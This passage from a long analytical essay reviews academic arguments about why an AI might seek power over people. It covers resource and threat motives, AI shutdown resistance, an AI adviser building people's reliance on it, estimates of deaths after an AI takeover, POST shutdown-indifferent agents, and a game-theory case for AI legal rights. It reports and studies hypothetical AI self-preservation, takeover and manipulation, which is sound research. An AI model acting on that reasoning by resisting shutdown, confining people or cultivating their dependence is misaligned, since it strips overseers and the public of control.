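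The reason is probably that Harris and Suo assigned rewards to pairs of positions. The AI might receive 0.9 when it is in a corner and the human is at a junction, but 0.1 when the human is one cell further on. Its reward therefore depends on where the human stands, and trapping the human gives it more control over which pair occurs. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own cell, agents that could pass through each other would not have affected each other's power, and the correlation would have been zero. "Independent goals" here means unrelated preferences about a world that includes the other agent. But an AI that calculates digits of pi and doesn't care where anyone stands would want to confine people only if they were in its way or had something it could use.

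The human in the maze also never adapts to the AI. The measure reflects how well habits learned without a capable AI still work when one is present, so it may exaggerate what people would lose. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs that rest on anecdotal examples. They also found that when the two agents had identical goals, their power was perfectly aligned, so the conflict came from the difference in goals, not the maze itself.

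### Gallow's case against

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumes random goals but finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with random desires about complete ways the world could go, including her own actions. In a single choice between two acts, those desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. If Sia had to choose once and for all between holding people and releasing them, the odds would be even.

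This seems to contradict Tarsney's result about inclusion only because the two make different assumptions about outcomes. In Tarsney's trees, different branches can lead to the same outcome, so one branch can offer everything that another does. If outcomes include the route the agent took, the branches have no outcomes in common, so neither branch's set of lotteries can contain the other's.

An agent can reasonably care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, for example, although stolen money would be just as useful as any other. But Gallow's random desires go much further, because they give each complete history its own value, unrelated to the value of any other. Few trained agents are likely to have goals like that. An agent that wants digits of pi would value all histories that produce the same digits equally, so Tarsney's results would apply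 again. Tarsney also remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Gallow finds three tendencies in agents with random desires. They favour acts that leave less to chance, they often favour keeping their own desires, and they favour choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources. For example, one such agent, Sia, might be offered a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer again each time she survives. She is much more likely to play roulette, because it leads to more choices.

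The tendency to keep more choices open would make Sia likely to delay releasing people, but unlikely to hold them forever. Suppose she can release them on any of ten days or never, and she values these eleven outcomes at random. She then has a ten in eleven chance of keeping control on the first day and a one in eleven chance of never releasing them.

Gallow doubts that removing people would leave Sia with more choices, and also points out that a plan to eliminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. That point is weaker once an AI has control. People under close guard can't respond in many ways, so releasing them could easily leave more to chance than holding them. However, the tendency to choose acts that leave less to chance may be slight. In an example with three acts, Gallow puts the probability of choosing the one that leaves least to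 chance at about 38 per cent, against 29 per cent for the one that leaves most.

### Newer answers to the open question

Since Tarsney's paper appeared, other researchers have modelled particular situations in which one party gains power at another's expense. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) describes simulated worlds in which an AI assistant learns to increase one person's influence over their surroundings, without knowing what that person wants. In some of these worlds, the assistant greatly reduced a second person's influence and rewards. Training it to increase both people's influence eased the problem but lowered the first person's rewards. The second person posed no threat to the assistant, but its original training gave it no reason to take them into account.

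Clark's argument doesn't assume that goals are random. It covers agents that expect no benefit from oversight. If such an agent's goal takes time to achieve, being stopped early means achieving less of it, whatever the goal is, so the agent has a reason to reduce people's power to stop it. Clark also uses this argument to reply to Gallow. He concedes that it shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The argument also depends entirely on the agent's motive to remove threats.

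Clark adds a reason why concern for people's welfare might not protect their power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people can switch off an AI that serves 8 billion, and that the AI wants to maximise everyone's total welfare. If taking control of those 1,000 reduced their welfare to zero, the total would drop by about one part in 8 million. The AI would accept that loss if freedom from oversight let it raise everyone else's welfare by slightly more than that. This assumes that only the overseers are harmed.

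Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, responds more directly to the problem with ranking power, citing both Tarsney and Thorstad on it. The paper's basic comparison counts one position as more powerful than another only if it is at least as good for every possible goal, so many positions can't be ranked against each other. For example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have advantages the other lacks. Oberman looks for a process that lowers someone's power on every goal at once, and identifies advice as one.

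In this model, an AI can only talk. With probability ε a person does what it recommends, and otherwise the person acts on their own judgement. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If ε starts at 0.2, η is 0.25 and there is no fading, ε rises to 0.4 after one such message and 0.55 after two.

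Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends. Suppose the right road home is worth 1 to a driver and the wrong road 0. A driver who knows the way but follows the adviser 40 per cent of the time can guarantee only 0.6. As long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, relying on the adviser more never increases what the person can guarantee for any goal and never reduces what the adviser can bring about. This holds even if the adviser always gives good directions.

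That is a stricter test than Tarsney's. Each of the friends ordering pizza has absolute power because of how the others would in fact behave, but none of them could guarantee a topping if someone refused to give way. So whether an AI's power takes anything from people depends partly on whether we count what they can get while it cooperates or what they could get if it stopped.

The adviser has a motive to build reliance even though nobody threatens it. If it earns reward from approval in each round and cares enough about later rounds, it benefits from using early messages to build reliance. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy never does this in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Oberman compares influence to a resource that the adviser invests in. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so checking the recommendations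 would not reveal it.

If a person's reliance never fades, the adviser's best policy is to build it early and then stop, because the adviser keeps its influence without further effort. Clearing that influence often enough removes the incentive to build it, and an outside limit on ε caps how much of their guarantee people can lose. The model leaves out people who use advice to think for themselves, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

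## Would resources alone give an AI reason to displace people who cannot threaten it?

Suppose an AI runs the power stations and the factories, and nobody can switch it off, change its goals or build anything that could do either. Whether the AI could be sure of this is a separate question, but assuming it removes the threat motive and leaves only the resource motive. People would still live on land that the AI could build on, under sunlight that it could collect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem implies that an agent with no interest in people would take both if it gained by doing so, but it doesn't establish how large the gain would be. The size matters because an AI with even a faint interest in people would have to weigh that interest against the gain.

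### What an indifferent AI would take

Nate Soares restates the case without mathematics in *But why would the AI kill us?*, assuming an AI that doesn't care about people one way or the other. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy. Soares says a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, though he warns that he is quoting the figure from memory. With the extra energy, an AI could think faster, design better machines and send out its probes sooner. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so probes that leave earlier can get to more of them.

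Soares argues that an AI could take resources from both Earth and the asteroids, in reply to the common objection that it could leave Earth alone because nearly all the matter and energy is elsewhere. It would have reason to harvest the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used, which is the same condition as in the theorem. Even if the AI went elsewhere for resources, that might not help people. If it built a Dyson sphere around the Sun, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, Earth would freeze.

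By Soares's own figure, the biosphere holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. A finished Dyson sphere would collect that much in roughly a thousandth of a second, so burning the forests could help an AI only while it was still building the sphere.

Being useful might not keep people alive, because an AI that could rearrange matter well enough could make a better worker or trading partner out of what a person is made of. Soares thinks cows survive partly because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and those no longer needed for work are kept because some people enjoy having them.

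### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Sunlight would stay valuable to the AI for much longer than the forests would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates how much energy an AI would lose by leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere for Earth. Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the sun, so the AI would give up that fraction of the sun's energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send you that amount, but being able to afford it doesn't give him a reason to do so.

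People might be able to get sunlight by trading with the AI. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

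The rule assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Freedonia gains one hour from the trade, but if Sylvania's land would save it two hours and nothing stopped it from taking the land, it would do better to take it. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky says it would be rather odd if they could.

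An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts, like the easy-to-please agents that Tarsney describes. Yudkowsky has several replies. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. An AI with a hundred different wants would have reason to seek more energy if it could always serve even one of them a little better. And a lazy AI might find that building a hard-working AI to serve it took the least effort. The first reply no longer applies once an AI has taken control, because no company is then free to build its successor. The other two still give reason to expect an AI to want a lot of resources, but they don't prove that every AI would.

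Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people alive could sustain them even in a far smaller solar system, and the size of ours would not lead an AI to spare people if it didn't already want them alive. He says the Arnault comparison depends almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to".

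### How little would an AI have to care?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, accepts that sparing people would use some resources but thinks the amount is small enough to change the argument. Replying to Soares, he guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everyone. He thinks the main danger from expansion is pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth, which would wreck the climate long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. The energy in the biosphere is negligible by comparison, and he thinks keeping Earth fit for people would delay that growth by closer to a month than a year.

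A month's delay matters so little because an AI would be settling galaxies over billions of years. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reaches similar figures. He thinks the delay would probably be under a month, and very likely under a year, and that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually reach.

So an AI spares people if it is willing to give up more resources for their survival than their survival requires. Because it requires so few, a very weak preference could decide the matter either way. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks minds form preferences messily, and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation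 that made it.

Soares replied that his essay was only about a completely indifferent AI. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. So the two disagree much more about how likely indifference is than about energy. Neither has strong evidence, because Christiano's examples all come from people, whose concern for others has a history that AI systems don't share, and Soares is predicting the values of minds that nobody has built.

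### A price or a share

It also doesn't follow that an AI that cares slightly about people would give up a small share of its resources for them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they get tired of peaches. Likewise, if saving Earth means giving up one galaxy, an AI with a slight preference for saving Earth will compare that preference with everything else it could do with the galaxy. Having a billion other galaxies doesn't change this, unless an extra galaxy becomes less useful to the AI as it gains more of them.

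Another reader of the Redwood Research post supposes that an AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. The reader concludes that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

But 8 million stars is a very small share of the stars within reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) uses an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, as ours does, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars and a billionth is 400 billion. The table compares these two amounts with what different AIs would give up.

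| The most the AI would give up for people's survival | Survival costs 400 million stars | Survival costs 400 billion stars |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million stars | People die | People die |
| 1 billion stars | People live | People die |
| One part in 100 million of whatever it can reach (4 trillion stars) | People live | People live |

The first two AIs will give up only a fixed amount of resources to keep people alive. A larger reachable universe makes them less likely to spare people, because the same month's delay loses more stars while that limit stays the same. The third AI sets aside a share of its resources for people, so the size of the universe makes no difference.

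Greenblatt says he means the third kind, an AI that would actually give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, rather than one that would only slightly prefer, all else equal, that they live. He finds this natural because people behave that way. Even people who mostly judge actions by the total good they do would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, and they would probably leave an alien species alone if doing so took so small a share of their resources. His critic replies that the amount a person will give up hardly grows with the amount at stake, a quirk that would badly hamper a superintelligence if it applied to everything. Greenblatt answers that advanced minds needn't care only about how matter ends up arranged.

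The theory covered so far partly supports the critic. To Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, twice the resources are worth about twice as much, so giving some up for people it slightly liked would mean the same loss however much it already had. An easily satisfied agent gets almost nothing from its billionth galaxy and could give it up for people with almost no loss. The slight-preference argument is therefore weakest for the agents with the strongest resource motive. Trained systems may fit neither description. For example, one that had learned a rule against killing people would not weigh their lives against resources.

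Other small preferences compete for the same resources. Yudkowsky remarks that if Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI might also have other uses for Earth itself, such as turning it into one large data centre or making it as beautiful as possible by a standard that has no place for people. And an AI may not act on a weak preference consistently enough to complete a long plan. Suppose an AI would choose to save Earth one time in a hundred if that took a single decision. If saving Earth took five steps and the AI chose afresh at each one with the same odds, it would complete all five about one time in ten billion.

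Greenblatt gives three conditions under which even the right kind of small preference would not save people. The AI might be impatient, so that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it cared about by waiting a month. It might never get round to acting on such a minor preference, as often happens with people and organisations. Or several AIs might be racing to expand and be unable to agree on limits.

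The race is the most troubling of these as a motive, because people could be harmless and still be in the way. Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start adds almost nothing to what all the AIs together will own, but it could give one of them a much larger share. That AI would then need resources urgently because other AIs, rather than people, threatened it, and the pressure to displace people would ease once the AIs had settled their dispute.

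### How many people would die for resources?

Greenblatt bases his overall guess about deaths from a takeover on separate causes, which correspond fairly well to the different motives for control.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Closest motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people | Resources |
| Taking power or holding on to it | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people, on the same condition | Threat |
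| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | No figure, but an 8% chance that many die | Values left by training |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people | |

For expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has some small reason to keep people alive and a 20 per cent chance that such a reason isn't enough. This gives about a 70 per cent chance that the AI has a small reason and that it is enough. He then raises the estimate to allow for the possibility that the AI cares much more, or doesn't want to expand quickly.

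Even an AI that didn't care about people might have a small reason to keep them, if somebody else, such as aliens it expected to meet, would give it something in return. Greenblatt also counts deals between parties that never make contact, where each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. He later estimated only about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people, so most of his optimism rests on these deals. Soares thinks the deals offer little hope, and that aliens might accept a recording of people's brains instead.

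If we leave out the second row of Greenblatt's estimate, which covers the threat motive, roughly a third of people would still die, nearly all of them because of expansion. On his numbers, the resource motive is at least as deadly as the threat motive. He later became less optimistic about expansion, guessing a 35 per cent chance that it kills more than half of humanity and a 25 per cent chance that it causes something close to extinction. All of these are quick personal judgements on a question with no data, and Greenblatt calls the post low-effort notes.

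A critic of his estimate expects outcomes to be much more sharply divided and thinks a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. Without assuming a takeover, the critic gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills fewer than 1 per cent of people and a 29 per cent chance that it leaves either nobody or a tiny captive remnant. That leaves 8 per cent for outcomes in between. One reason the critic gives is that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them.

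This argument works only if people can fight back. If they can't, an AI could kill some of them by accident and leave the others alone without any risk to itself. The critic also gives a reason that applies even if people are harmless. Machines can work in a much wider range of climates than people can live in, so an AI that changed the climate to suit its factories, without considering people, would probably make Earth uninhabitable for everyone at once.

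### Spared and still governed

An AI that gives up some resources to keep people alive won't necessarily give up more to leave them free, and the ways of sparing people that require the least are also among the most controlling. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move everyone into them, and then keep expanding while the oceans boiled. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would probably delay the AI by up to a year, or three at most. On those guesses, letting people stay at home could delay the AI around ten times as long as moving them into shelters.

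Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers could take even fewer resources over the long run, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total or less. Many people would regard that as death, and Greenblatt counts it as death if the person would still object after thinking it over.

An AI that slightly preferred people to stay alive, but did not care whether they were free, would choose the shelters. It would then control nearly every detail of their lives, although they posed no danger and it had no use for their obedience. It would remove them from the land to get the resources there, and its slight preference for keeping them alive would lead it to confine them when it might otherwise have killed them.

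The AI's need for resources could become a weaker reason to control people over time. Accommodating them would set the AI back mainly by delaying it at the beginning, when Earth is its only industrial base. A few decades later, according to Greenblatt, it could give people a star using less than one part in a hundred billion billion of its resources. If the AI minded at all that people were confined, it could then let them go with little loss to itself. But it would have no reason to if it cared only that they were alive.

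An AI that cared about more than people's survival could also control them in worse ways. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's small preferences would interact with its other preferences. In their analogy, people who want to protect nature might still, if they could, remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change some things about them.

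Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but steer them towards something it liked better. It might separate everyone so that they couldn't hurt each other, then grant them wishes that ruined most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect something stranger, if people survive at all. The examples don't show how likely these outcomes are, but several describe lasting control by an AI that has nothing to fear from people and wants nothing they own.

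One commenter on Soares's essay thinks that AI systems trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. An AI with that value would see no need to create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone. This would give it a reason to stop controlling them as well as not to kill them. But it would have to give up more resources to act on this value, since people left alone would go on using their own planet.

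*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder outcome. Nesov expects that AIs will value people's welfare at least slightly and that supporting people will take few resources, so humanity will survive and may live very well on a tiny part of the reachable universe. He doesn't expect a mature superintelligence to exploit anyone. Farm animals suffer because farmers get something from them, but a superintelligence could make better versions of anything people could provide. A less advanced AI might need human workers, but it would no longer have that reason to control them once its own machines improved.

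Nesov uses "disempowerment" mainly to mean being left with so little. People could still make their own decisions for as long as their allotted matter and energy lasted, but they would have no say in how much of either they got. He compares the AI's rule to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does without coercing anyone. The comparison holds only if people's decisions don't matter to the AI. Someone replying to Nesov called this balance very fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would share real power with them.

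## Would an AI in control ever have reason to treat the human threat as over?

Before an AI could treat the human threat as over, it would have to know that people were harmless. Even then, it might displace them for their resources. Good behaviour under guard would not show that people were harmless, because the AI would also have to consider the residual threat, the danger they would pose if released. Whether control ever ends depends partly on how small that threat would have to become before the AI stopped acting on it.

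### Could people build another one?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but says that another superintelligence built by humans could be a problem for it. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it owned from whatever they built next. This would also be easier than monitoring them, because the AI would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while people did their best to fool it.

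How much the AI would have to watch depends on what it would take to build and run a second superintelligence. If that took a chip factory and a power station, the AI would have a few large sites to guard, and it would probably have seized most of them already. But if a few old computers were enough, it would have to watch everywhere they could be hidden.

Christiano replied in the comments that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested several superintelligent AI police for every person. They would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and they could also look after people's habitat and control its technical systems. The AI would not need to invent anything for this, since it would use the same secure machines everywhere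 else.

Suppose each of 8 billion people had three guards, and each guard used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. The guards would need 2,400 gigawatts in total. That is less than one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output, but roughly two thirds of what the world's power stations generate today. An AI that had only just taken over, and still depended on those power stations, could not easily power that many guards. Christiano makes a similar exception for weak AI systems, which might find it hard to be sure that people were no threat without killing them.

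The two sides also disagree, in effect, about which defenses the AI would build even if people posed no threat. If it expected to meet other powerful AIs, it would secure its machines against them, and guarding against people too would take little extra work. But if people were the only danger, killing them would remove the need for any of these defenses.

Neither side expects the AI to leave people unguarded, since people are dead in Soares's version and live with the police indefinitely in his critics' version. Life under the police might still be comfortable. Soares considered it unlikely that people would survive confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", and the commenter who proposed the police replied that the AI would need few resources to avoid imposing either restriction. People would then have good technology and a small share of the universe's resources,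 but the police would still have to stop them from building certain things.

### When would guarding people stop being worthwhile?

If an AI made Clark's comparison afresh each year, it would keep control as long as

p × L > C

Here p is how much releasing people would add to that year's chance of a revived threat, L is what the AI would lose if the threat revived, and C is what the AI gives up by keeping control for a year. All three reflect the AI's own estimates and values, so C includes anything it values that control prevents, such as discoveries free people might make or useful trade they might offer. The table uses invented numbers for an AI that values everything it has at 1 trillion units and would lose all of it to a rival.

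| | Cheap control | Costly control |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of a revived threat | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Loss if the threat revived | 1 trillion units | 1 trillion units |
| Expected yearly loss from release | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Yearly cost of control | 10 units | 5,000 units |
| What the AI does | Keeps control | Releases people |

In the first case, the AI would keep control until the added chance fell below 1 in 100 billion a year. In the second, people are just as dangerous, but the AI loses more by controlling them than it protects.

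Christiano's figures were meant to show that an AI need not kill people to be safe from them. But they also imply that the AI would have reason to guard people indefinitely, because guarding them takes so few resources that even a tiny danger would justify it. If the guards use a trillionth of the AI's resources, and a rival could take everything, they are worth keeping whenever they reduce the chance of that loss by more than one in a trillion.

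An AI in control would always see some chance that people could become dangerous, so its control would end only if that chance became too small to be worth guarding against. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why a competent agent avoids giving anything that might happen a probability of exactly zero. If an agent did this and revised its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence could raise that probability. The agent might even accept a bet that would lose it everything if the event happened and gain it nothing otherwise.

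The loss might also shrink once an AI had spread to many stars, because a rival that started on Earth might be able to take only a small part of what the AI owned. If that part was worth 1 billion units, the expected loss in the table would fall to 1 unit a year, and even the 10-unit guard would use more than it saved.

The AI could also keep some controls and lift others. Guarding the chip factories would protect it from most of what Soares describes, and reading the letters of farmers who have no computers would add very little. An AI that weighed the effort of enforcing each restriction against the protection it gave would stop reading the letters first. Control would then narrow to a ban on building rival AIs, which could last long after people had regained most of their other freedoms.

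### Goals that an agent could finish

An AI that wants as much of something as possible always has more to lose. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving it a goal it can finish may not solve this problem. He imagines an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are real. Checking again makes it slightly more likely that it has succeeded, so it has reason to keep checking and to build more computers to check with.

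People remain a threat to such an agent for as long as they could interrupt the checking or steal some paperclips. The agent wants nothing except its million paperclips, so it has no better use for the guards, and C is zero. Any expected loss from releasing people, however small, is then enough reason to keep control of them.

One objection is that an AI with several goals would have reason to stop checking for threats, just as a person stops counting the spoons when dinner needs cooking. However, having several goals doesn't help if the AI can doubt whether it has achieved any of them. An agent that wanted a designer suit, a designer handbag and an expensive watch could suspect that each was a fake and keep testing them indefinitely. Control does take resources away from goals that can always use more, but an AI with such goals would also lose an enormous amount if a rival took over. The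 goals most likely to end control are those that control itself damages, such as a wish for people to run their own lives.

Seizing the planet to recount paperclips might also provoke people to resist, and their resistance might be more likely than a miscount to spoil the result. This is a good reason for an AI with a quota to meet not to take over in the first place. Once it has taken over, however, the same reasoning supports keeping control, because releasing people would give them another chance to resist.

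Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Until the milk arrives, hoarding resources or improving itself would only delay the delivery. Afterwards, the AI could still be unsure whether it had delivered the milk and start checking, because if it had failed, a late delivery would be better than none.

A deadline removes this reason. If the AI must deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does in the eleventh minute can affect whether it succeeded, so it no longer has a reason to check, to guard anybody, or to release anybody. If it had locked people in a room to keep them out of its way and built robots to watch the door, it would gain nothing by recalling the robots when the ten minutes were up, and they might stand there until they broke down. An agent with a short deadline also has no reason to prefer a temporary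 lock to a permanent one.

An AI with a recurring goal, such as making ten million paperclips every year, would have to limit how much it recounts last year's paperclips, because it needs resources to make this year's. But it would also have a new quota to protect each year, so its motive to control people would last as long as the goal did.

Developers could instead limit how hard the AI tries, for example by having it stop once it was 99 per cent sure of success. But it might need to keep people under guard to become that sure, or it might get there by building a second AI with no such limit. Penalising the agent for every hour of work and unit of energy it used would work better, because it would then stop controlling people once the danger no longer justified the effort. The penalty would have to cover the work of any machines the agent had built, or it could avoid the penalty by having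 them do the guarding.

### Agents that do not mind when they shut down

Thornley aims to remove an agent's motive to avoid shutdown directly, whatever else the agent wants, by training it to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however good or bad either is. Thornley takes this lack of preference to mean that the agent would choose between them at random.

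This is different from thinking the two lives equally good, because then a small improvement to either one would settle the choice. Thornley uses ice cream as an example. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can either let people shut it down or spend one paperclip's worth of resources resisting.

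| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown after one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips made if it lasts one step | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of shutdown after two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips made if it lasts two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser resists because its expected utility is 1.8 if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A POST-agent compares only lives of the same length, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it lasts one step or two. Thornley proves that, given some further assumptions about competence, such agents never resist when resisting would mean giving up something they value. The main assumption is that an agent won't give up anything to change the odds between options when it has no preference among them, just as you wouldn't bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a wheel of flavours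 if you had no favourite. The agent acts like someone who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die. Such a person would still invest for the future but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive.

Suppose an agent of this kind already controls people, and guarding them reduces its output by 1 paperclip a year. If released people could do nothing but send the shutdown signal, the agent would stop guarding them, because for any given lifespan it would make 1 more paperclip a year by letting them go. But if they would also do 3 paperclips' worth of damage to its factories each year, guarding them would leave it with 2 more paperclips a year than releasing them, so it would continue.

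Thornley wants agents to protect themselves against damage of this second kind. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot should wait for a gap in the traffic, and a POST-agent would. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 units or nothing before its scheduled shutdown, an average of 2. If it waits, it earns 3 for certain. A useful robot needs this caution, but the same caution would give an AI reason to guard against a rival superintelligence, which could wreck its plans much as a car could wreck the robot. POST therefore removes the motive to stop people from using the off switch but leaves most of the danger that Soares describes.

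Thornley expects POST-agents that misbehave to do so openly, since hiding takes resources, and people could then shut them down and retrain them. This argument is good while people still have a working switch, but much weaker once they have lost it, because a POST-agent won't spend resources to cause shutdown any more than to prevent it. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent unintentionally blocks the only shutdown button by building its paperclip factory on top of it, and would not move the factory to uncover the button. Thornley proposes that people install several separate switches beforehand. If a POST-agent had already locked people out for some other reason, it would stop spending resources on locks that only prevented shutdown, but it would not spend any to remove locks that needed no upkeep.

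The evidence that training can produce such agents comes mostly from very simple environments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins on a small grid. The agents received a lower reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and they learned to vary the length while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

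Thorstad objects that POST training can make agents much less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the POST-trained agent does so only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thornley acknowledges the related problem that POST-agents can be reckless. A POST-agent would steal $2 with a 99 per cent chance of being shut down rather than earn $1 honestly with a 1 per cent chance, even though surviving would let it earn another $100. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and train it not to steal.

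Thorstad also doubts that agents need to be indifferent to shutdown, because their preferences could instead change when people ask them to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. An AI that cared about people's wishes could have preferences like these, and it would also take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on might do serious harm. If people asked for control back, such an AI would have a reason that a POST-agent lacks to return it, even if that set back its other goals. But an AI that had taken control against people's wishes would probably have ignored such requests already.

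## Could law or agreement remove the reason to fight?

Training would keep Thornley's agents from resisting shutdown. People could also try changing their own behaviour. If an AI could count on people not to delete it or rewrite its goals, it would have less reason to take control in the first place, whatever it wanted. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what promises people could make that an AI would have reason to believe. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue.

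### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein's argument covers AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that reason strategically (they predict what others will do and plan accordingly), and that have moderate power. People can't reliably control such a system, but it would take a real risk by fighting them. The argument leaves out weaker systems because people can turn them off, and far stronger ones because law could do little about them.

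Under today's law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company often has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent is worth much less to it than a replacement with an 80 per cent overlap. An AI that foresees this has reason to disable the company first. But the police, the courts and perhaps the army would take the company's side, so the AI has reason to disable them too. Because a half-finished attack would invite a counterattack, each side has reason to disable the other permanently.

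The table shows the payoffs Salib and Goldstein use. The argument depends on how the numbers compare, not on their exact values. An attack by people can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by doing the same. Attacking is better either way, so it is the AI's dominant strategy. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each from peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

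Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that earlier writers had neglected the possibility that an AI might try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence, although Omohundro's chess robot already had that motive. But the threat explains only part of the payoffs in this table. Even if the AI knows that people will never attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking them and 3,000 by leaving them alone, because attacking gives it resources that people would otherwise have used. Salib and Goldstein recognise this second motive, remarking that from the AI's perspective people waste resources by pursuing their own goals.

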